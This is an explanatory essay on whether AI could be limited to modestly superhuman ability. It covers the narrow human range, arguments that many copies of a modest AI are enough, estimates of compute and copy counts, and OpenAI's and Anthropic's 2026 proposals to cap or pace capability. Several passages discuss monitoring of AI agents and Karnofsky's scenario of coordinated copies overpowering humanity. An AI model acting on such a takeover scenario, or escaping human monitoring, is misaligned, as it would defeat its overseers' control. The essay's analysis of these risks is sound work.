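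Physics therefore leaves a lot of room for faster and larger minds, though how much it leaves for more efficient ones is disputed. Such minds would not necessarily think better, as Vinge's dog illustrates. Yudkowsky himself expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, and notes that humans did not come to dominate the planet by evolving the fastest neurons.

### The narrow human range

The argument that better thinking is possible and would matter relies on the large effects of small differences between brains. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky's example of the top of the human range is the mathematician John von Neumann, whose scientific output was far more than twice an average person's, although his brain was apparently less than twice as large. *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that the gap between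 a village idiot and Einstein looks vast but is tiny next to the gap between a village idiot and a mouse. If so small a gap separates ordinary people from the discoverer of relativity, another step of the same size might matter as much.

This picture assumes a scale of intelligence with definite distances, which nobody has, but the history of the brain gives it some support. The brains of human ancestors grew as their algorithms improved. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. If extra thinking had been worth little, mutations that let a brain do the same thinking with less tissue should have led to smaller brains and freed energy for other uses, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient.

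He also sees no sign that each successive improvement took evolution ten times as long as the last, as it might have if returns had fallen steeply. He admits that these facts give almost no numbers. The growth stopped, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people. Brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, and some people have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent.

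A serious objection, close to Chollet's point about culture, is that people did not reach the Moon by individual brainpower, and that there are far more people than chimpanzees. Perhaps the main gain came from crossing a threshold, the ability to accumulate knowledge, and no later improvement will bring a comparable gain. Yudkowsky raises this objection and replies that people may have barely crossed the threshold. They can't copy a skill from one brain to another, whereas AI systems might work like thousands of Einsteins who share their thoughts directly. He concedes that going from no accumulation to a little could be worth more than going from a little to a lot. But he asks why the printing press led to such large further gains if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit.

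The comparison between von Neumann and his colleagues avoids part of this problem. They had the same libraries and lived in the same society, so culture can't explain all of the difference. Luck and position might explain some of it, and scientists also give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Differences between people are still better evidence about the value of a slightly better mind than the difference between people and chimpanzees, though they suggest smaller gains.

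Games provide another test of whether the range of human performance is narrow, because AI should cross a narrow range quickly. AI Impacts has measured how long AI took in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* and in companion pages on Go (2020) and English draughts (2020).

| Game | Time from beginner to better than any human | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | Still improving in 2020 |
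| Go | More than 30 years | Still improving in 2020 |
| English draughts | About 38 years | Perfect play 13 years later |

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) calls the evidence that AI crosses the range of human ability slowly very convincing, but notes that Go programs went from never beating a professional to dominating the world's best players in six months. Image classification was also much quicker than the slow cases, as computers took three years to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's, according to AI Impacts (2020).

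These histories are an imperfect test of the narrow-range argument. A beginner and a champion differ mostly in how much they have practiced, and may have very similar brains. The crossing times also depend on how much money and computing power developers put in.

The records of the three games are stronger evidence against a sudden jump past people than against a ceiling far above them, because in none of the games did progress stop at the human level. A chess program from 1957 may have had a rating of about 800 Elo, though AI Impacts doubts its sources. About 49 years later, computers passed the record human rating of 2851, a gain of about 42 points a year. By July 2020 the best machine had reached 3558, a gain of about 50 points a year since computers passed the human record. Ratings from different pools of players are only roughly comparable, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

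### Learning from people

Language models may be different, since they learn mainly from text that people wrote. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in that text. A perfect imitator of it would write like a person, so a model's progress might level off near the ability of its best sources, in which case a plateau at the human level would not be a coincidence.

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A chemist reporting the yield of a reaction reads it off an instrument, but a model predicting her next words has to work it out. The training task therefore has no ceiling at the human level, though this does not guarantee that training will take a model past that level. A model can also reduce its errors by learning style and common facts, and many experimental results are too noisy to predict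 from the preceding text.

An imitator can also outperform its teachers if they make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models on chess games between players rated up to 1000. When the models nearly always chose the move they gave the highest probability, they played at about 1500. The most common choice of many weak players is often better than the choice of any one of them. This method removes errors but is unlikely to find a move that none of the players would consider. It also produced no similar gain when the training games came from players rated up to 1500.

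Reinforcement learning is a more direct way to surpass human teachers, because it rewards success rather than similarity to what people do. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go without any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human professionals. That network predicted the professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but was weaker at Go.

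Developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models, usually with verifiable rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that this training made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. But when both were given many attempts, the original models solved more problems than the trained ones. On this evidence, the training mainly taught the models to choose reliably among solutions they could already produce. The experiments used fairly small models, so they don't establish a limit for larger models trained for longer. AlphaGo Zero also shows that reinforcement learning is not inherently limited to human ideas. A plateau near the human level is more plausible in work such as novel writing, where, as Ord worries, people still have to supply the judgment.

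### A path, and something to gain

Even if AI could far surpass people, developers need a way to get there. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI either to stall early or to get past that stage and improve quickly. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, better software could plausibly speed up AI progress even with no new hardware. Neither view follows from the physical limits, which don't depend on whether known methods keep working.

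There must also be room to outperform people at tasks that matter. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. It imagines a mind with as much computing power and memory as one likes, but still subject to the laws of physics. No lesser AI could do anything that this mind could not. In draughts, for example, the mind could not improve on the perfect play that computers reached in 2007.

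Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI may need a strong lead in only one or two respects, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors, who used relatively small advantages to dominate other societies. But the Spanish were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, and smallpox and local allies helped them a great deal. The example shows that a modest advantage can be decisive, but not that greater intelligence would provide one.

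Yudkowsky suggests judging where faster thinking would help by what limits progress in each field. Astronomers use every available minute of telescope time, so thinking twice as fast would help them little. Mathematicians wait mainly for their own ideas, so they would gain more. Most laboratories close at night, and he infers that researchers limit progress there more than instruments do. This inference is a little hasty, because cell cultures keep growing overnight.

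One of his examples has had a partial test. In 2013 he thought that if an AI could predict protein structures by reasoning alone, molecular factories might follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting single protein structures in 2020, and biologists now use it widely, but no such factories have followed. AlphaFold is a narrow program, while Yudkowsky was thinking of a general intelligence that would use its predictions. Still, AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and a chemist who knows a protein's shape still has to find a drug that binds to it and test whether the drug is safe.

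## The case that many copies of a modest system are enough

Even if AI can become only slightly smarter than the best human experts, developers could run an enormous number of copies at high speed and around the clock. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called such a population a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Some writers think the number of copies matters more than how smart each one can become. If they are right, these copies could together do much of what people hope or fear a godlike system would do, even if no one ever builds one.

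### A hundred thousand von Neumanns

Wei Dai's *Modest Superintelligences* (2012), a short post on the forum LessWrong, is an early version of this argument. Dai, a computer engineer, wanted a plan that would work even if an intelligence explosion was impossible. He proposed groups of minds, none smarter than John von Neumann, that together could outcompete everyone else and prevent global catastrophes.

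MSI-1, the smallest group, consists of 100,000 human clones at von Neumann's level, raised from birth to work together on one goal, such as building MSI-2. MSI-2 is ten billion whole brain emulations of von Neumann, computer simulations detailed enough to think as he did, each running at ten times human speed. MSI-3 has 10²⁰ such emulations running at a thousand times human speed. Dai also imagined new institutions that would keep the emulations rational and united.

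He thought a country with MSI-1 would have a reasonable chance of gaining an insurmountable lead in whatever technology mattered most next. He explained in the comments that the lead has to be large because, without an intelligence explosion, a narrow lead can't become decisive. He put the cost at $10 million per clone and about $100 billion in total, comparable to the Apollo programme. But that pays for only 10,000 clones, the number he used in the later discussion, and 100,000 would cost $1 trillion.

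A commenter asked why the world's many educated people don't already amount to a superintelligence. Dai replied that ordinary groups coordinate badly, while clones with the same upbringing would have similar values, and that hardly anyone is as able as von Neumann. He guessed that 10,000 copies of the most intelligent person alive would achieve much more than the 10,000 most intelligent people, because the 10,000th is far less productive than the first. His evidence, that very few people have a "known for" list on Wikipedia as long as von Neumann's, is weak because luck and timing also affect such lists. Another commenter mentioned the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator far beyond what any one person could build. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to build it, and they were neither clones nor all geniuses.

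Another reason to doubt the plan is that a clone would share von Neumann's genes but not the non-genetic luck that contributed to his ability. If he was one in a billion, he was about six standard deviations above average. If genes account for half of the variation between people, a typical clone would be only three above, about as rare as one person in 750. On the same assumptions, only about one clone in 90,000 would match him. Every copy of a trained model starts with exactly the same abilities, so Dai's argument works better for AI than for the clones he began with.

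### What copies have and people lack

Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) explains why developers would copy an AI even if they had trained only one. More copies can do more useful work, and they are more efficient if they share what they learn. Ngo, an AI researcher, compares such a collective with humanity, which overtook chimpanzees through shared culture rather than any one person's intelligence.

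Every member of Ngo's collective is generally intelligent, so members can switch roles. The collective can also reorganise itself, for instance by changing how members debate a claim before accepting it. People find it much easier to improve their institutions than their brains, but a commenter replied that an AI's internal design may be much easier to change than a brain.

Ngo concedes that the parts of a single mind work together more efficiently than separate minds do. He thinks a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. If so, developers might do better to build one larger mind than to run two copies, unless a ceiling on intelligence prevented it. But he gives no evidence for his claim about brain size, and the weak correlation between brain size and IQ suggests that size alone would not be enough.

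Copying also saves a great deal of training. A country that needs a thousand more surgeons has to train each of them for a decade or more, but a developer trains a model once and every copy starts with the result. Experience can be copied too. If one copy spends a week learning how a factory's machines tend to break down, its operator can save the record of everything it has read and written, then start fifty copies from that point, each as familiar with the factory as the original. A firm could also fill every post with a copy of its best expert, whereas today it has to hire the second best, the third best and so on.

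Copies don't sleep, tire or lose interest. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents can work for longer than people, take in large bodies of information instantly and draw on broader knowledge than any person has. An operator can pause a copy for a year, and it will resume without forgetting anything. If it makes a bad mistake, she can restore it to an earlier state. She can start ten copies from the same point, have each try a different approach and keep the best result.

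Some of these advantages have limits. Developers normally leave a model's weights, the numbers they set in training, unchanged while it works, so what one copy learns reaches the others only through notes or further training. But Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, suggest in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that AI could accumulate knowledge much faster than people if millions of copies learned on the job and pooled the results. Copies also share faults, so if one misreads a safety rule, the others will probably misread it too.

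### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than people, if there were enough copies and they acted together. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compares the copies to a planet full of highly skilled people trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will therefore already have enough computing power to run a great many copies. Karnofsky measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Drawing on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that the model takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing one by the other gives the total running time:

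10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run themselves, which could soon increase their number to billions.

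The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training takes. If training took four months, the same computers could run about 950 million copies at a time. The result is just as sensitive to the computing power needed to run each copy, which Karnofsky set at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her central estimate and the same training run, the total falls to about 30 million copy-years.

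Karnofsky assumed that this AI would arrive around 2036, as a single system able to do any work that a person can do remotely. Denain and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI used for running its models in 2025 could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At that rate, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would take about 274 years. But OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and four more years of such growth would cut the time to about one year. Developers are unlikely to keep up that pace for long unless AI transforms the economy, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

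### Counting copies in 2026

The hardware that exists today gives a different count, which doesn't depend on the size of a future training run:

copies = computation available for running models / computation per copy

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025 (90% range 1.25 to 2.19 million). OpenAI devoted roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to running models for users, which would be about 870,000 chips. The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million. If the other four divide their chips in the same way, about 3.1 million run models. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million AI chips were operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

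How much computation each copy needs is much less certain. A copy might need 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain, or 10¹⁴, Karnofsky's figure. Existing models may need less. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2025, used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At 50 tokens a second, that is 5 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The table assumes that each chip does as much useful computation as Denain and colleagues estimate for OpenAI.

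| FLOP per second for each copy | OpenAI (870,000 chips) | Five developers (3.1 million chips) | All AI chips (12–16 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (brain estimate) | 210,000 | 740,000 | 2.9–3.9 million |
| 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 2.1 million | 7.4 million | 29–39 million |
| 3 × 10¹³ (GPT-5, high estimate) | 7 million | 25 million | 96–129 million |
| 5 × 10¹² (GPT-5, low estimate) | 42 million | 148 million | 580–770 million |

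OpenAI could therefore have run somewhere between 200,000 and 42 million copies at the start of 2026. Epoch AI expects the world's computing power to roughly triple during the year, which would triple the figures in the last column. The largest numbers are for GPT-5, which was not moderately superhuman. A moderately superhuman system might be larger or have to reason for longer. If it needed ten times as much computation for the same hour of expert work, the same chips would do a tenth as much of that work. The first systems to surpass the top experts may therefore be scarce, though developers may later find ways to run them with less computation.

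Denain and colleagues also estimate how many people it would take to do the same work. They put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would match that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 often needs more tokens than a person for the same job. On METR's software tasks, it used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Denain and colleagues estimate 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Using the chips OpenAI had by the end of 2025 would raise the central estimate to about 13 million.

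*Compute as People*, an informal blog estimate, equates half an hour on an H100 with an hour of expert labour. At that rate, OpenAI's 870,000 chips would do as much work as about 5.2 million people working eight-hour days. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of three, but both cover only tasks AI can already do.

Companies have published few actual counts. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. They worked as many hours as about 131,000 full-time employees. *Counting AGIs* estimates that only thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent AI progress. The count of 30,000 agents is far lower than one might expect from the table, but it excludes the copies that serve Anthropic's customers.

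### From copies to worker-years

Suppose a developer runs one million copies, each at ten times human speed. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy can work all 8,760. The copies would then do the following amount of work each year:

1,000,000 × (8,760 / 2,000) × 10 ≈ 44 million worker-years

Working around the clock multiplies the total by 4.38, and speed multiplies it by ten. The result is about 4% of the labour of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. A single copy would finish a worker-year in 200 hours, or just over eight days. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* makes a much bolder projection, that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. The same calculation gives 219 million worker-years.

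Faster copies need more computation. If a copy that thinks ten times as fast as a human uses ten times as much computation as one at human speed, a million fast copies need as many chips as ten million human-speed ones. The million fast copies would take up between a quarter and a third of all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 at Karnofsky's figure for human speed, or about three times as many chips as existed then at the brain estimate.

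Current models also probably don't work at ten times human speed. At 50 tokens a second, a copy writes 180,000 tokens an hour, about six times as many as a person thinks in that time. But GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks suggests that it works at between about a fifth of and nearly twice a person's speed. At those speeds, a million copies would supply between 0.8 and 7.9 million worker-years, well short of 44 million.

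### What the sum leaves out

The sum treats every hour as useful work and leaves out the people who have to supervise it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), automated monitors at Anthropic check every action before an agent carries it out, and they analysed more than a billion decisions in August. Checking those decisions by hand, at ten seconds each, would have taken about 17,000 people working full time that month.

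People review very little of what Anthropic's agents do. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and only about 50 of the most serious cases go to humans. A million copies working ten times as fast as those agents would produce about 330 times as many cases for human review, or nearly 17,000 a week. A few hundred reviewers could probably handle that, but they would have to rely on automated monitors for everything else.

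Copies may also duplicate one another's work, since a million identical copies given the same problem may often try the same approach. The *effective number of copies*, meaning the number of independent thinkers the group is worth, could be far below a million. Dividing the work helps, because one copy can spend months on chemical engineering while another learns accounting. But Anthropic finds that current agents struggle to work together as equals. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 agents as one team, a thousandth of the million copies considered here.

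Electricity for one fast copy would be cheap, but powering a million would be harder. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Half of that, divided among the copies in the table, gives each between 23 watts and 4.5 kilowatts. At Karnofsky's running cost, a copy at ten times human speed would also draw about 4.5 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $4,000 a year, which is very little for 44 worker-years. A million such copies would need 4.5 gigawatts, more than twice OpenAI's total capacity.

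Most of the price of a copy comes from the chips and the buildings that house them. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, at $10 per million tokens, while the engineer might earn $50 to $100. Real projects can cost more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes a research project in which nine agents worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 per agent per hour. At that rate, running one copy all year would cost about $197,000, and running a million would cost $197 billion, about four times what OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026 (about $50 billion).

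Agents are expensive partly because they read much more than they write. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. According to *AIが“一から”Cコンパイラを作る 16体のClaudeチームが成功* (Raymond, 2026), they read about 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of about $20,000. That is about $143 per million tokens written, 14 times the price that Denain and colleagues used, though the choice of model may explain some of the difference. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, still considered it far cheaper than hiring people to do the same work.

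The price of running a copy could rise as copies become more useful. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If a copy could do almost any job, firms would compete for the available chips until an hour of its work cost nearly as much as that work was worth. Copies might then be common in chip design and drug research but too expensive to answer a small shop's emails.

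## The proposal to limit by agreement how smart AI becomes

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI developers stop short of what they could build. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as people become more capable. A company would also have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. If every developer accepted such limits and set them low, superintelligence could stop at a modest level above humans even though neither physics nor engineering required it to.

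### Why limit a system that behaves well

Altman and Brockman want limits even on perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that behaves as people intend, because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Such a system would presumably stop when told to, but people could still lose control if they couldn't judge its work. Suppose an AI drafts a country's budget and no official can follow its reasons. The finance minister can refuse to sign, but she can't tell a good draft from a bad one, and after ten good years she will probably sign whatever she gets. She will then have stopped making the decisions, even though the system has never disobeyed her. She also couldn't tell if the system stopped being aligned.

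OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the capability of the most advanced AI grows each year. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, signed it, as The Decoder reported. It also proposed that an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power.

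Sutskever later left to found Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would help a great deal, though he wasn't sure how to do it. He was thinking of extremely large systems, such as one running on a continent-sized computer cluster. OpenAI's position that month, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, was that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. The 2026 proposal is stricter in principle than that position, because it could hold back even an aligned system, but it is vaguer than the 2023 version, which included an inspector.

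Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they also leave open what part governments would play, and they give no timetable. In a post that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduced, Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

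The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) was blunter, calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*. That is true for now, because the proposal sets no number and so forbids nothing, and how far the limit rises with confidence would depend on whose confidence counts. But Altman and Brockman do say that the first threshold should depend on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. They say that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If developers agreed on a test of monitorability, and a model failed it, the limit would have some force.

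### Perplexity as a yardstick

Any limit needs a measure. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text that it did not see in training:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th correct token before seeing it. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options each time. Its perplexity is also 8 if it gives half of the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/32. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1.

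Pachocki reports the natural logarithm of this number, or log-perplexity, for OpenAI's pretrained models, measured on the company's own computer code. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The table converts his approximate scores back into perplexity and into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigns to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
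|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown, but "transformative" |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between the model behind the original ChatGPT and one that solved open mathematical problems. A limit on it would therefore have to be precise to about the second decimal place.

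Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary tests because new models soon score near the maximum on those, while perplexity has remained informative since GPT-2. He also expects AI to contribute more and more to its own development. He thinks it could conceivably produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that progress in alignment and monitoring would be unlikely to keep up. He wants developers to commit to a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

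One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki did not settle on which milestone to use, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

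### What the score misses

Pachocki admits that laboratories test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and its model has a log-perplexity of 1.0, while a rival's cuts the same text into 200 tokens and its model has a log-perplexity of 1.2. The rival's model predicts the text better despite its higher log-perplexity, because its total error is 240 and the first model's is 250. Dividing each total by the length of the text in bytes, and by ln 2 to convert it to bits, gives 0.36 bits per byte for the first model and 0.35 for the rival's, a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

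Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested switching to bits per byte. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also ran its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that this comparison is direct because both companies use the same tokenizer and text. The comparison shows that rivals can share a test if they want to. However, InfoCom points out that outsiders can't verify any of the scores without access to OpenAI's code.

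A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. When a model reasons at length before answering, it solves many more problems, but its perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, although the company introduced its reasoning models in that time. A limit agreed in 2023 and set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress that came from reasoning. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubtful.

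No one knows the lowest score a model could achieve, either. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a name, so the log-perplexity can't reach zero. An improvement from 0.70 to 0.68 on OpenAI's code would remove a fifth of a model's avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but half of it if the floor were 0.66. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, the most dangerous advances may produce the smallest changes in the score.

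The score also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Developers who agreed to stop at 0.70 would therefore not know which capabilities they were preventing. Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz questions how much of the leap in mathematics came from better prediction, since most things about OpenAI's models were improving at the same time.

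Many of the people who raise these problems still welcome the scores. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits, and Mowshowitz thinks even scores that can't be compared across companies would show how fast each company is progressing. He has urged Anthropic to publish its own, though he grants that the rules for newly listed companies may prevent it until mid-December. Suleyman endorsed publishing the scores and working towards coordination, which does not amount to accepting a cap.

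### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic announced its own restrictions on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but will now wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It wants to use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision, and the delay will be longer if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

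Anthropic has also begun a voluntary 14-day waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help build its successors. The wait is meant to prevent rapid, autonomous cycles of self-improvement. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports.

Such a wait would have the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, if each new model is so much better at research that work on the next one effectively can't start without it. The wait would then add a fixed number of days to the *generation time*, the time that one round of improvement takes. If a round takes 180 days, a 14-day wait makes it 8% longer and a 90-day wait makes it 50% longer. If AI shortens the round to 14 days, the 14-day wait doubles it, and the 90-day wait makes it more than seven times as long. However fast research becomes,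 a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year.

But developers can usually keep working with the previous model in the meantime, so the real slowdown would be smaller. The rule also doesn't limit how much each round may achieve, and a developer could try to avoid it by releasing many models, none "significantly" more capable than the last.

Amodei's approach has a different aim from OpenAI's. He wants authorities to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, a proposal that resembles Altman and Brockman's second principle. But the measures that WPXI and Asianet Newsable describe don't limit how far AI may surpass people. Amodei considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

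He calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By these figures, the American lead would be gone after four to nine such delays if Chinese developers didn't slow down. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one.

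Voluntary delays are also hard for others to plan around. After an earlier round of pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that temporary decisions to slow down were only a first step. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, which states that the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic has since delayed a model, but it remains free to reverse that decision.

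### What a limit on each model leaves free

Even if developers agreed to limit each model's perplexity and kept to the limit, they could still run as many copies as they could afford, as fast as their chips allowed, and let each copy reason for as long as they liked. Epoch AI expects the world's computing power to triple in 2026. If it kept tripling every year and the models stayed the same, there could be 27 times as many copies after three years.

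Altman and Brockman want a limit because they think people can't control what they don't understand. But with a million copies at work, every model could pass a monitorability test while people lost track of what the copies were doing together. Automated monitors already do nearly all the checking of Anthropic's agents.

Developers could fill part of this gap by limiting computing power as well. In their 2023 statement, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which depend on how many copies run and how fast. But limiting computing power alone would be a poor way to limit capability, since better algorithms let the same chips run a better model. An agreement meant to keep the world within a bounded scenario, and to keep that scenario manageable, would probably need limits on both capability and computing power.

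*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) recommends restricting what AI systems are allowed to do and what knowledge they can reach, rather than concentrating on how intelligent they are. Luuk uses a simulation to support the argument that intelligence has little effect on the world without knowledge and the power to act, but concedes that this protection is weaker in purely digital work.

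### Smarter than which people?

A limit "relative to people" needs a scale that covers both people and machines, and perplexity is a bad one. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token of ordinary internet text than even fairly small language models. By that measure, AI became superhuman years ago, when it could not do most office jobs. Perplexity may help rank models against one another, but it doesn't measure how far a model is ahead of a good mathematician. Measuring that would require testing people and models on the same tasks and deciding how to combine the results, which brings back the problem that "twice as smart" has no agreed meaning.

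Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as human capabilities grow, but they also don't specify whether those capabilities include what people can do with AI. One reason to include it is that a mathematician with a good AI assistant may be able to check a proof she couldn't follow alone. But then each new model would make people more capable, which would raise the limit and permit the next model. If only unaided abilities count, new models would hardly raise the limit, but it might forbid systems that people with good tools could safely supervise.

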